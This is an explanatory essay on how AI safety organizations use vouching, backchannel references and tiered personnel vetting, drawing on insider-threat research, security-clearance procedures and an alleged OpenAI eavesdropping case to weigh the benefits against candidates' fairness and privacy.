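# Vouching and Backchannel References in Hiring for Sensitive AI Safety Work

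## What vouching and backchannel references are, and why AI safety employers use them

A reference is an account of a job candidate from someone who has worked with them, taught them, or known them in some other way. Candidates usually name the people to contact, but some employers also seek backchannel references by privately questioning acquaintances they share with the candidate. Organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have particular reason to do this because some of their staff handle material that could do great damage in the wrong hands, and because people in the field tend to know one another.

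Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities before their release wants to hire a researcher, Dana Reyes. She would test models that almost nobody outside the developer has seen. Reyes gives the names of her doctoral supervisor and a former manager, who are her **listed references**. (A *referee* is anyone who gives an employer information about a candidate.) The hiring manager then notices that Reyes once spent a year in the same research group as Tom Okafor, an old colleague of the manager's, and calls him. Okafor is a **backchannel reference** because the employer found him without Reyes naming him, and she may never learn of the call.

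Definitions of a backchannel reference differ slightly. *Yes, You Should Check References*, Kaplan-Moss's guide for people who hire software engineers, defines it by the mutual connection between employer and referee. Snyder's *42% of job references are secret* defines it by the candidate's not knowing about it. Usually both conditions hold, but a reference can meet only one. If the nonprofit warns Reyes that it will ask around, Okafor is still a backchannel reference, because she did not choose him.

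**Vouching** for someone means recommending them in a way that puts your own reputation at stake. If Okafor tells the manager only that Reyes finished her projects and got on with the group, he is giving information without risking his reputation. He is vouching for her if he says that the nonprofit should hire her and may hold it against him if she turns out badly. Her doctoral supervisor could vouch for her too, since the term applies no matter who found the referee.

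Suppose a friend at another organization once warned the manager that Reyes had shared a colleague's unpublished results, a claim the friend had heard from someone else. Private warnings passed between acquaintances, outside any formal procedure, make up a **whisper network**. They can protect people who would be afraid to complain openly, but they can also keep a false story going for years, since Reyes cannot answer a charge she has never heard. If several managers agree not to hire her, whether through an informal understanding or by putting her name in a shared file, they have a **blacklist**. A call to Okafor informs one hiring decision, whereas a blacklist rules Reyes out with employers who have not yet met her.

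### What the employer is afraid of

Sensitive work in AI safety mostly involves model weights, dangerous information or confidential policy. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer has no reliable way to get the copy back. Reyes might never handle any weights, since an outside tester can often work by sending questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. An engineer who maintains those computers may have access to the weights themselves.

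Reyes would certainly handle infohazards, which are true information that could cause harm if it spread. If she finds a prompt that reliably gets a model to help design a pathogen, that prompt is an infohazard, and the fact that it exists may be one too. Her colleagues in policy may see draft legislation, a government's negotiating position, or what a company told a regulator in confidence. A leak of this material may not physically harm anyone, but the organization can lose the trust that gave it access.

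Hiring Reyes could turn out badly in several ways. The most dramatic is deliberate theft, but she might also leak information without meaning to, by talking too freely at a party. She might show poor judgment by publishing a finding before the developer has fixed the fault, even if that breaks no rule. She might also treat her colleagues badly or not be very good at the job.

References are more useful against some of these failures than others. A work test, where the candidate does a sample of the job, reveals incompetence fairly well but not mistreatment of colleagues. Kaplan-Moss, who is chiefly concerned with mistreatment, calls references the last line of defense against it. A good interview question will often expose a bully, Kaplan-Moss argues, but a few people are both good at the work and smooth enough to bluff through a question about conflict, and only someone who has worked with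 them will know. References also catch more ordinary mismatches. A friend of Kaplan-Moss hired someone for a public-facing role who turned out to be very uncomfortable with the attention.

After a year in the same group, Okafor should know how Reyes treats junior colleagues and how she takes bad news. He may know whether she can keep a secret. He is less likely to know whether she would steal, and if she never had access to anything worth stealing while he knew her, he has little evidence for his good opinion of her honesty.

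### How many people there are to ask

AI safety is a small field, though just how small depends on who counts. In September 2025 the organizations devoted to it had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 the figure had been about 400. Both numbers leave out many people who do safety research at a university or a company under some other name. A wider estimate, in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, is that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice.)

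The most recent headcount, from Olson's March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), covers only the largest companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI, whereas the total of 1,100 includes only about 25 there. A few months of hiring alone cannot explain a gap that wide, so the counts must use different definitions of "safety". The most one can say with any confidence is that the whole field has between one thousand and a few thousand people.

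The field is small enough that mutual acquaintances are easy to find. As a rough estimate, suppose that everyone in a field of N people knows 50 others, chosen at random, well enough to have an opinion of their work. A hiring manager and a candidate will then share 50 × 50 / N acquaintances on average. If N is 1,100, the average is about 2.3, and the chance that they share at least one is about 90 percent. If N is 3,000, the average drops to 0.8 and the chance to a little over half. In an occupation of 100,000 people, only about one pair in forty would have an acquaintance in common.

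People in AI safety tend to know each other in clusters, and much of this clustering goes back to effective altruism (EA), a movement to do good by evidence and reasoning, which funded and staffed a good deal of the early work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography of this community by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks with a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. People who already rely on reputation to decide whose research to believe can easily come to rely on it to decide whom to hire.

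Clustering makes a shared acquaintance more likely for candidates inside the circle and less likely for everyone else, so the method works worst on outsiders, whose numbers are growing. Research fellowships, in which newcomers work under a mentor for some months, expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more people than the field's dedicated organizations employed the year before. For some of these graduates, the mentor may be the only person in AI safety who has seen them work. Most of the recent growth in published safety research has also come from people with no tie to the established organizations or their funders. The share of the field that a well-connected manager can check with a few phone calls is therefore probably shrinking.

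### What practitioners say they do

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety employers about vouching or backchannel references. The available evidence is a handful of accounts by individuals describing their own habits, some of them from outside AI safety. People who are proud of how they check references are presumably more likely to write about it.

*Some surprising hiring practices I follow* is the fullest account from inside the community. It is a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, by a manager with more than ten years of hiring and occasional grantmaking in the movement. The manager first notes that reference customs vary a great deal between sectors. Large companies and local governments often confirm only in writing that a person held a certain job between certain dates. This spares the employer disputes over bad references, stops bosses from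 using the threat of one to bully their staff, and leaves less room for nepotism. Academics write long letters for young researchers with few publications and compare them with their peers, for instance by calling someone the best student they have taught all year. Start-up founders sometimes advise talking to practically everyone who has known the candidate.

The manager suggests two causes for these different habits. The first is how much a single hire matters. A large company or a local council can absorb a mediocre employee, but one mediocre early employee may decide whether a start-up survives. The second is the size of the candidate pool. A recruiter of senior legal executives works with a small set of specialists, knows people who have worked with any candidate, and can expect the truth from them because they will all have to deal with one another again. An AI safety organization resembles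 the start-up in how much each hire matters and the legal recruiter in how small its pool is, so if the manager is right about the causes, informal references ought to suit it.

The argument about stakes seems sound, and it is stronger for a job like Reyes's than for the average start-up job. The argument about honesty is less convincing. Okafor has a reason to be truthful because he will have to deal with the hiring manager again, but he will very likely have to deal with Reyes again too, which is a reason to be kind.

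The manager looks for a broad range of referees, ideally people who have worked with both the manager and the applicant, partly because it is then easier to allow for how effusive each referee tends to be. The manager adds that people in effective altruism are generous with their time when asked. But one reader replied that requests for informal references were becoming more frequent, and that they now turned most of them down, mainly because the candidate had not agreed to the reference.

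Ulrik Horn, in *What I've learned from informal background checks in EA*, goes further and skips listed references altogether. Horn thinks they reveal little and that asking a trusted friend is quicker than tracking down a stranger whom the candidate picked to say something nice. In Horn's experience, the best informants have worked directly with the person, preferably when things were going badly. But Horn is mostly describing checks on possible partners and funders rather than formal hiring, and asking them for a list of referees would feel out of place. Horn has backed out twice after such checks, each time because of several small signals rather than anything dramatic. Horn had good alternatives both times and concedes that others might have read the signals differently. Because Horn backed out, there is no way to tell whether either decision was right.

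Snyder, who used to run the software company Textio, recorded the calls that came in about its former employees. Over 12 months there were 48 calls about 41 people. Candidates had asked for 28 of the calls, and the other 20, or 42 percent, were backchannel. This is one person's record from the technology industry at large, and it may well overstate how common the practice is, because a former chief executive is especially easy to find without the candidate's help. Callers also seem not to be very selective about whom they ask. Snyder had last worked with 39 percent of the people more than five years earlier, and had worked with 15 percent of them for less than 18 months. Snyder declined to give feedback on 11 of the calls, mostly because Snyder had nothing useful to say about whether the person could do the job.

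The same account helps explain why employers use backchannel references. Snyder agrees to be a listed reference only when the feedback would on balance help the candidate, and otherwise suggests asking someone else. An employer who calls only listed references will therefore not hear from Snyder about a candidate the feedback would hurt. Snyder has given an explicitly negative reference only twice, both times to a backchannel caller and about someone who had behaved unethically at work. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate how candidates' choice of referees and referees' reluctance to give bad references filter out the information that an employer worried about trust would most want.

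### When they ask

Employers who value references disagree about when to collect them. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity then based in Berlin, received 66 applications when it was hiring two analysts. Applicants completed a form and a test of general mental ability, then work tests, then interviews. Staff called referees only during the last stage, a trial week, when four candidates remained. The calls didn't change the outcome, but staff found them so informative for the time they took that they considered making them earlier.

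Several people in the movement disagreed. One wanted employers to call referees even later, after deciding to make an offer if the references were satisfactory. Applicants feel that they can ask a busy professor or a former boss for only a limited number of favors, and some will not apply for a job that requires a reference at the outset. The professor might be happy to help, but the applicant has to guess. However, academic employers routinely ask for as many as three references in the first round, and academics do not seem to resent it, perhaps because a supervisor can reuse a letter. A middle course is to call referees when choosing whom to invite to a trial, when a bad reference can still save both sides a week's work.

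The worry about favors matters much less when the employer doesn't ask the candidate for names. Reyes doesn't use up a favor when the manager calls Okafor, but her present boss might hear that she is looking for another job. The earlier employers make such calls, the more candidates run that risk for jobs they will not get. Kaplan-Moss and Snyder both see the danger but disagree about timing. Kaplan-Moss makes backchannel calls early, but only to people who can be trusted to keep quiet, and treats the answers as a light screen. An enthusiastic report may move a candidate up the queue for interviews, and a bad one is a reason to dig deeper in them. Snyder wants the calls at the very end, never to anyone at the candidate's current employer, and only if the candidate has known from the start that they are coming.

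For a job like Reyes's, an early call gives the nonprofit time to test a worry in the interviews and the work test. A late call exposes only the one or two people the nonprofit seriously means to hire, but if Okafor then says something alarming, the manager has only a few days to find out whether it is true and probably already wants to hire the candidate.

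## Deciding which jobs need a trust check and how deep it should go

Even a well-timed call is risky for Reyes, since a careless or spiteful answer from Okafor could lose her the job. If the job gave her access to nothing sensitive, the employer would gain little from the call. So before the nonprofit asks anyone about Reyes, it should work out how much harm someone in the job could do. It should decide this for each job rather than each candidate, since a manager who decides case by case will probably investigate strangers closely and wave through friends of friends.

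US federal agencies already base the depth of a background investigation on the position. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, directs federal agencies to use a common Position Designation System. An agency looks at a position's duties, estimates the damage that misconduct by its holder could do, and assigns a level of risk and sensitivity. That level determines the depth of investigation for everyone who applies for the position.

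Suppose the nonprofit has three vacancies besides the one Reyes wants. A fundraiser would see donors' details but no unreleased models. A policy analyst would read draft legislation that a ministry has shared in confidence. A systems engineer would run the computers that store the results of every test, including the prompts that got a model to help with a pathogen. For the fundraiser, the nonprofit could reasonably confirm only identity and work history and ask the usual questions about performance. It has good reason to ask people who have worked with the analyst whether the analyst can keep a confidence. The engineer could do the most damage of the four and warrants the most thorough check, even though Reyes's job sounds more dangerous.

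### Three tiers and five levels

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, applies the same idea to companies that build the most advanced models, focusing on their foreign employees. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, and the company had to shut out its own foreign staff for more than two weeks. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from the most advanced models. The article cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so the laboratories would have lost much of their talent under a rule based on nationality.

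The article proposes three tiers of vetting instead. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people. Employees who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would also face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The phrase comes from US arms-export rules and covers regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The few people who could move raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would be in the top tier. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would assess their answers using criteria adapted from government security clearances, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. It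 would then vet them continuously. The article sets no recheck interval for the lower tiers.

Reyes would fall in the middle tier, because she would test unreleased models for these dangers. But a review of her foreign contacts would not address most of the nonprofit's worries, such as whether she once shared a colleague's unpublished results or how she treats junior staff. It would also burden some honest candidates more than others. Someone who phones their parents in China every week would face questions about continuing contact with Chinese nationals that a colleague with no relatives abroad would not.

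Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed scheme in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft dated March 2026 and posted that May. SL5 is Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, defined for a whole organization's defenses. An organization at that level could plausibly withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. The standard comes from a task force housed at a nonprofit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at the leading AI companies falls short of SL5.

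Within such an organization, every position gets one of five *sensitivity* levels, which are different from the security levels. The sensitivity level depends on the position's access to protected models and to the systems that keep them secure. The standard describes the lowest and highest levels and leaves the exact boundaries of the middle three to a companion document, but its requirements for each level show roughly how they progress.

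| Sensitivity level | Who falls in it | Vetting | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff with baseline corporate access | Background disclosure form; recheck every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| 2 | Staff with access above the baseline | Same form | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | Staff with intermediate access | Same form | Also reports foreign contacts and limits outside jobs |
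| 4 | Staff with high access, who still need an escort in the most protected areas | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees | Also gives notice of travel and accepts that some actions need a second person |
| 5 | Custodians of model weights | Same interviews; recheck every 13 months | Also accepts special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

Rechecks become more frequent as the level rises, but not by much. Over five years, a baseline employee would have three rechecks and a custodian of the weights would have four. Either would also have a new check when moving to a more sensitive role or if monitoring revealed something worrying. The organization would review the level of every position once a year.

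The two proposals differ on how to check ordinary employees. The Just Security proposal would only check most staff against official lists. The standard would require everyone, from level 1 up, to fill in a private version of the SF-86, the long form about their past that applicants for a US security clearance complete. That is a lot to ask of a fundraiser, but it makes more sense at the organizations the standard is meant for, where a foreign service might spend years and up to a billion dollars on an attack and would be willing to start with someone junior. A nonprofit with 20 employees and no model weights on its computers has little reason to copy it.

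Neither scheme helps much with policy analyst roles, because both focus on models and the technology around them. An employer can easily extend the principle by asking what the analyst could leak and whom the leak would hurt. But the harm is harder to grade, because the damage from a leaked negotiating position depends on who reads it and when.

In the SL5 standard, conversations with referees about character and reliability begin only at level 4. Hiring managers in the effective altruism community use them much more freely, though with somewhat different aims, since they also want to know whether a person is good at the work. But an employer who justifies a secret call by pointing to dangerous information should be able to say what that information is. The employer could not do this for the fundraiser, and the ordinary reasons for checking a reference apply equally to a call the candidate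 knows about.

### What companies and governments do now

The companies have shared only an outline of their own vetting. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting and monitors for insider risk, according to a summary of the newspaper's reporting, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). "Strict" might mean a search of criminal records or a day of interviews. The company has recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

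OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security since August 2025 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA) sits on its board. People with these careers know how foreign intelligence services recruit insiders, and they come from institutions that vet people through formal investigations. But they are used to legal powers and government records that no company has, so their presence alone is weak evidence of how good the companies' checks are.

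Anthropic wrote in the papers it filed with the US securities regulator before its shares were listed in November 2026 that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors might put pressure on staff after they join. Lawyers tend to make these lists of risks for investors as long as they can, but Anthropic reported the targeting by false applicants as something that had already happened.

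A check before hiring is well suited to catching a false identity, because the lie already exists when the candidate applies, and documents, former employers and a meeting in person can expose it. A backchannel reference may do this better than a listed one. An impostor can give an accomplice's phone number as a former manager's, but cannot easily get someone the hiring manager has known for years to say they shared an office. That contact would still have to confirm that the person interviewed is the one they knew, because impostors sometimes use a real person's name and history. Failing to find anyone who has met the candidate proves little, because the manager might also find no one who has met an honest newcomer to the field.

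The US government has offered to help companies vet personnel. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't specify what that help would involve.

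Government help could fill a gap in private vetting, because an agency can search records that a company cannot see and may know that a candidate's supposed former employer is a front. Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited and leave open whether any company can vet well enough against foreign intelligence services without government help. This is partly why they want a second person to approve any critical operation on the model weights.

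Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access, which would also ease some conflicts with state privacy law. But this has the main fault of a whisper network, which is that candidates can't see or answer the claims against them. If an agency confuses Reyes with someone of the same name, the nonprofit receives a recommendation against her, and neither she nor the nonprofit can check the reasons for it. A partnership that includes vetting therefore needs a way for candidates to appeal, perhaps to a reviewer who is allowed to see the reasons.

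Government bodies that employ AI researchers can use state vetting. In job advertisements from 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, required a criminal record check and the civil service's baseline standard, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions. It strongly preferred candidates eligible for a further counter-terrorism check, and asked for higher clearance only in particular roles, which it would name in the advertisement. Applicants could therefore find out before applying how deep the vetting would go. Private employers can easily do the same, and mentioning background calls in the advertisement would also give candidates time to object to a particular referee.

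### What a check before hiring can catch

Most insiders, unlike impostors, apparently don't intend harm or deceit from the start. The best-known evidence is the Insider Data Collection Study, published in 2013 by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the government's adviser on protective security until the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) replaced it in 2023. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. For the study, CPNI analyzed cases from the UK and overseas to find out how they happened and what might have prevented them. A summary in NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015) attributes most of the acts to employees who had no malicious intent when they joined and whose loyalties changed later.

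Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people will one day betray their employers. Four of them join intending to do so, and the other 16 turn later. A pre-hire check that catches half of the first group and none of the second would stop 2 of the 20. Even a perfect detector of bad intentions would stop only 4, because the other 16 have none when they are hired.

These are weak grounds for dismissing the check, because the study could count only insiders who got in and were later found out. Many of the employers presumably screened their applicants, and anyone they turned away never became a case, so infiltrators may be scarce in the data partly because screening works. CPNI's *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021) gives some support to this reading by warning that poor screening can let in someone who joins deliberately to misuse access. A trained agent who quietly copies documents for years is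 also less likely to appear in the data than a clerk who steals in anger and gets caught.

The check may also reveal something about people who become threats after they are hired. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a training course built on this research, describes a common path to an insider act. It starts with predispositions that make stress hard to bear, such as psychological problems or having nobody to turn to. Next comes pressure at work or at home, followed by behavior that colleagues can notice, such as hostility, withdrawal or attempts to reach things outside the person's job. The employer may then make matters worse by handling the person badly or doing nothing. Only the predispositions exist before hiring, and they are a poor basis for rejecting anyone, because many loyal people have been depressed or have few friends in a new city. NPSA also cautions that not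 everyone who starts down this path becomes a threat.

A better question is how the candidate has behaved under pressure. If Okafor saw Reyes lose an argument over authorship and then quietly delete a colleague's files, he has seen something close to what the nonprofit fears. It would be mildly reassuring if she had gone back to work instead, although he cannot know how she would behave in five years after a missed promotion and a divorce.

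It is unclear how often resentment lies behind insider acts. The British study found disaffection in many of its cases, ranging from mild disengagement to the main reason for the act, and found that managers had contributed by leaving grievances unresolved. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), which draws on about 1,100 cases, recorded signs of disgruntlement in only 51 of them, or 4.6 percent. The two projects most likely counted different things. An investigator who interviews a thief's boss will hear that the thief disliked the boss, which court papers may never mention.

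In the same American collection, outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14 percent. Even a flawless review of foreign contacts and other outside ties would have found little among the other 86 percent. The share recruited or induced by outsiders may well be higher among AI insiders, since foreign services are surely more interested in model weights than in an average company's files, but nobody has enough cases to know.

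### The recorder at OpenAI

A case from October 2026 has shaped much of the discussion. Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the company found an audio recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The criminal complaint alleges that the engineer had been near the room about half a dozen times that month without authority to use it, and had repeatedly searched for information about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded the engineer coming in and checking behind the television.

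A court filing reported in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) alleges that the engineer also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture. The complaint does not explain what the engineer meant to do with any recordings. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data.

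No court has yet tested these accusations. The reports also don't describe how OpenAI vetted the engineer or when the alleged contact began, so the case isn't evidence that a better check before hiring would have made a difference. If the allegations are true, though, they raise two difficulties for anyone who bases the depth of vetting on how much access a job gives.

The first is speed. Prosecutors say the visits to the conference room, the discovery of the recorder and the arrest all took place within about six weeks. A recheck every 13 months would probably have missed them. The evidence in the complaint comes from cameras and records of the engineer's searches, which no former colleague could have supplied.

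People can also reach more than their job descriptions suggest. The engineer allegedly wanted to hear a conversation, and an employee only needs to be in the building to do that. Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared code does not include the weights. If the five are right, a job title is a poor guide to how much vetting a person needs. The nonprofit might put its office manager in the bottom tier for never touching a model, and overlook that the office manager books the rooms, keeps the spare keys and knows when the director is abroad.

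Employers can vet more people or give fewer people access. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) favored tighter limits on access. Limits also spare candidates a good deal of prying. If the nonprofit keeps its dangerous prompts where only Reyes and two colleagues can read them, it must vet only three people closely instead of twenty.

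### How biosecurity handles the same problem

Laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens have faced this question for longer. Since 2002, US law has required anyone who wants access to certain listed pathogens and toxins to pass an FBI risk assessment. The assessment is mostly a database search for grounds that bar a person outright, such as a serious criminal conviction, and doesn't include talking to former colleagues.

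In 2008 the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and some outside experts doubt the conclusion. He had worked at the laboratory for about two decades before the attack, so if the FBI was right, even someone who vetted him thoroughly when he was hired would have had to predict what he would do 20 years later.

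The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether to introduce a national reliability program for people who work with these pathogens. Such programs already existed for people who handle nuclear weapons and can include psychological evaluation, drug tests and constant supervision. In its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, the board advised against a national program. It found too little evidence that these measures reduce the risk from insiders to justify the burden on research institutions, and it worried that the measures would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred to strengthen the existing checks and build a culture in which scientists take responsibility for one another's conduct and raise concerns.

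The board did not show that screening fails. Attacks by laboratory insiders are so rare that a screening program could halve their number and nobody could tell from the record. The same will be true of the theft of model weights, at least for some years. Until that changes, employers will have to choose their checks without proof that those checks prevent theft, and any employer who claims to have such proof is mistaken.

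The US government later required more than the board had advised, though only for the most dangerous pathogens. Under rules from 2012, a laboratory that holds agents such as the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing them afterward. It must also have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Laboratories with less dangerous agents still rely on the FBI's database search.

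The duty to keep watching matters because colleagues are usually best placed to notice a change in someone's behavior. NPSA's *Monitoring and assessment* describes organizations in the British study where one department knew about an employee's troubling behavior and never told the others, so some insiders carried on longer than they otherwise would have. Reyes's manager at the nonprofit should therefore know which changes would be worrying and whom to tell. The hiring manager's call to Okafor can settle whether Reyes was discreet and decent in the year he knew her, but for the years after that the nonprofit will have to rely on her coworkers.

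## Choosing whom to ask and what to tell the candidate

The hiring manager does not have to call Okafor. The nonprofit could speak only to the references Reyes has already offered, her doctoral supervisor and a former manager. It could insist on hearing from particular people in her past and ask her for their phone numbers. It could also ask around, with or without telling her. The choice determines how much say Reyes has over who speaks about her and how much she finds out.

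### Four ways to choose referees

If the nonprofit calls only Reyes's listed references, it will learn much more about her strengths than her faults. Her supervisor watched her work for years and can describe it in detail, but Reyes picked people who like her, and careful referees such as Snyder agree to be listed only when they expect to help. Reyes runs almost no risk, because she knows who will get a call and can ask them to be discreet. Her future colleagues may suffer if her referees leave out how she treats junior staff, and rival candidates with better records may lose out because their referees are less eloquent.

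The software company Sourcegraph gives candidates less choice over their references. Under its *Reference checks* policy, the hiring manager reviews the candidate's work history and interviews, then decides whom to hear from, typically former managers or colleagues. The company asks the candidate for those references and promises never to call anyone without explicit consent. If Reyes lists her first and third bosses, the nonprofit can ask for the second. Telling candidates about the plan may also help. *Who*, a hiring handbook cited in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, advises employers to tell each candidate that they will want to speak to the candidate's boss after the interview, because candidates then answer more accurately.

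A former boss may still have missed a lot, because people tend to behave better toward those who set their pay. A junior colleague may have seen more, but the nonprofit cannot ask for that colleague by name if Reyes's résumé doesn't mention them. Requiring a reference from a particular manager can also hurt a candidate who left because that manager harassed them, or who quit after a public dispute over safety. The nonprofit should let such a candidate explain and propose someone else who saw their work during the same period.

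An employer who wants to hear from people the candidate wouldn't think to suggest can ask for general consent to a backchannel. Osman, in *Soliciting Back-Channel References*, part of a guide to hiring engineers, suggests telling candidates that the employer may contact people it knows who may also know them, and asking whether anyone should not find out about the application. The employer can also name the person it means to call. That gives the candidate more control, but the referee may not want the candidate to know about the call. With general consent, the nonprofit can reach the labmate who shared an office with Reyes. But it won't hear from anyone she rules out, and a referee might still gossip.

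If the backchannel is secret, Reyes can't rule out any referees or prepare them. Osman writes that hiring teams often find backchannel referees through a candidate's LinkedIn connections without the candidate knowing. They do this far more for senior jobs, and almost certainly will for senior jobs in places like Silicon Valley, where many senior people know each other. Secrecy also keeps the employer from hearing the candidate's side. If Okafor says that Reyes once shared a colleague's unpublished results, the manager can't ask her about it without revealing the call. Perhaps the colleague had told her to share them. Reyes may lose the job over a misunderstanding that one question would have cleared up, and Okafor, her friend, will have contributed to that without telling her.

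### Would the candidate accept the call?

The reader of the EA Forum post who turns down most requests for informal references gave several reasons. Some hiring managers had asked about people who were reporting to this reader at the time. Those people had often already said that they were looking for another job, but if they hadn't, the request alone would have revealed it. The reader also asks, as a "smell test," whether the candidate would be okay with the call if they knew about it. Many informal references seem to fail this test, and giving one feels to the reader like breaking the candidate's trust. So the reader now usually asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's consent first.

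A defender of secret calls could reply that this test is too easy to fail. A candidate who has leaked secrets would object to any call that might reveal it, and nobody thinks that objection should count. It seems fairer to ask what an honest candidate who understood how dangerous the work was would accept. That candidate would probably tolerate a call to Okafor. They would still object to a call to their present boss, because they could lose their job over it and the nonprofit could learn much the same from someone else.

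The defender also replies that candidates pick people who will say little that is negative. Osman notes that some employers trust backchannel referees more because these referees usually have a tie to the hiring team, and so have more reason to be fair and honest with it. People close to the candidate may hold back criticism for fear the candidate will trace it to them.

General consent answers most of this second worry, because Okafor's frankness probably depends much more on whether Reyes will learn what he said than on whether she knows the nonprofit is making calls. The nonprofit can tell her about the calls and still keep the answers confidential. She might guess that Okafor is on the list and call him first. That would do the nonprofit some harm, although if one friendly call changed his account, he was not a very reliable referee to begin with.

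The manager loses more by letting Reyes exclude people. Suppose eight people have worked closely with her, two of them saw her mistreat a junior colleague, and either would say so if asked. A manager who secretly calls two of the eight at random has a 46 percent chance of reaching at least one witness. If Reyes may exclude one person and picks a witness, the chance falls to 29 percent. A third call raises it to 43 percent. If she can exclude as many people as she likes, she will exclude both witnesses and the chance is zero. So it seems sensible to let her exclude one person without giving a reason, and to ask for a brief reason if she wants to exclude more.

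The other worry, that a call will expose her job search, is harder to remove. The nonprofit can promise not to contact anyone at her current employer, and Osman's question lets her mention a friend of her boss. But Okafor may play football with someone on her team. The nonprofit can lower this risk by making few calls, late in the hiring process. In a field of a few thousand people, though, it cannot guarantee that nobody will talk, and it should tell Reyes this before she agrees.

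### How security clearances do it

The US government also uses both kinds of referee when it decides whom to trust with secrets. An applicant for a top-secret clearance fills in the SF-86, the form that the SL5 standard would have AI companies adapt. The applicant names three people who know them well, along with past supervisors and people who knew them at previous addresses, and signs a release that allows investigators to question others. An investigator then interviews the applicant and people named on the form, and asks who else knows the applicant. Investigators call the people they find this way "developed references." The applicant doesn't choose these people and may never learn who they were, but knows from signing the form that investigators will talk to people the applicant didn't name.

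A nonprofit could easily copy the habit of asking each referee for another name. Reyes's supervisor could refer the manager to a labmate whom nobody at the nonprofit has met. The method works just as well for a candidate from an unfamiliar university.

An applicant whom an agency finds unfit for access to classified information can contest the decision. Executive Order 12968 (1995) requires the agency to explain the decision in writing, in as much detail as national security and the law permit. The applicant can request the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing, and appear in person before an official from outside the investigating body. If the agency still refuses access, the applicant can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Employees of defense contractors normally receive a statement of reasons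 and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

In effect, the government runs a backchannel and gives the applicant limited procedural rights against it. The Privacy Act lets an agency withhold the identity of a source to whom it promised confidentiality, and the head of an agency can suspend parts of the procedure when following them would harm national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have generally refused to review the merits of a denial since then. An applicant may therefore spend months answering an accusation from someone whose name they never learn. But they at least know what the accusation is, and Reyes would not know that after a secret call to Okafor.

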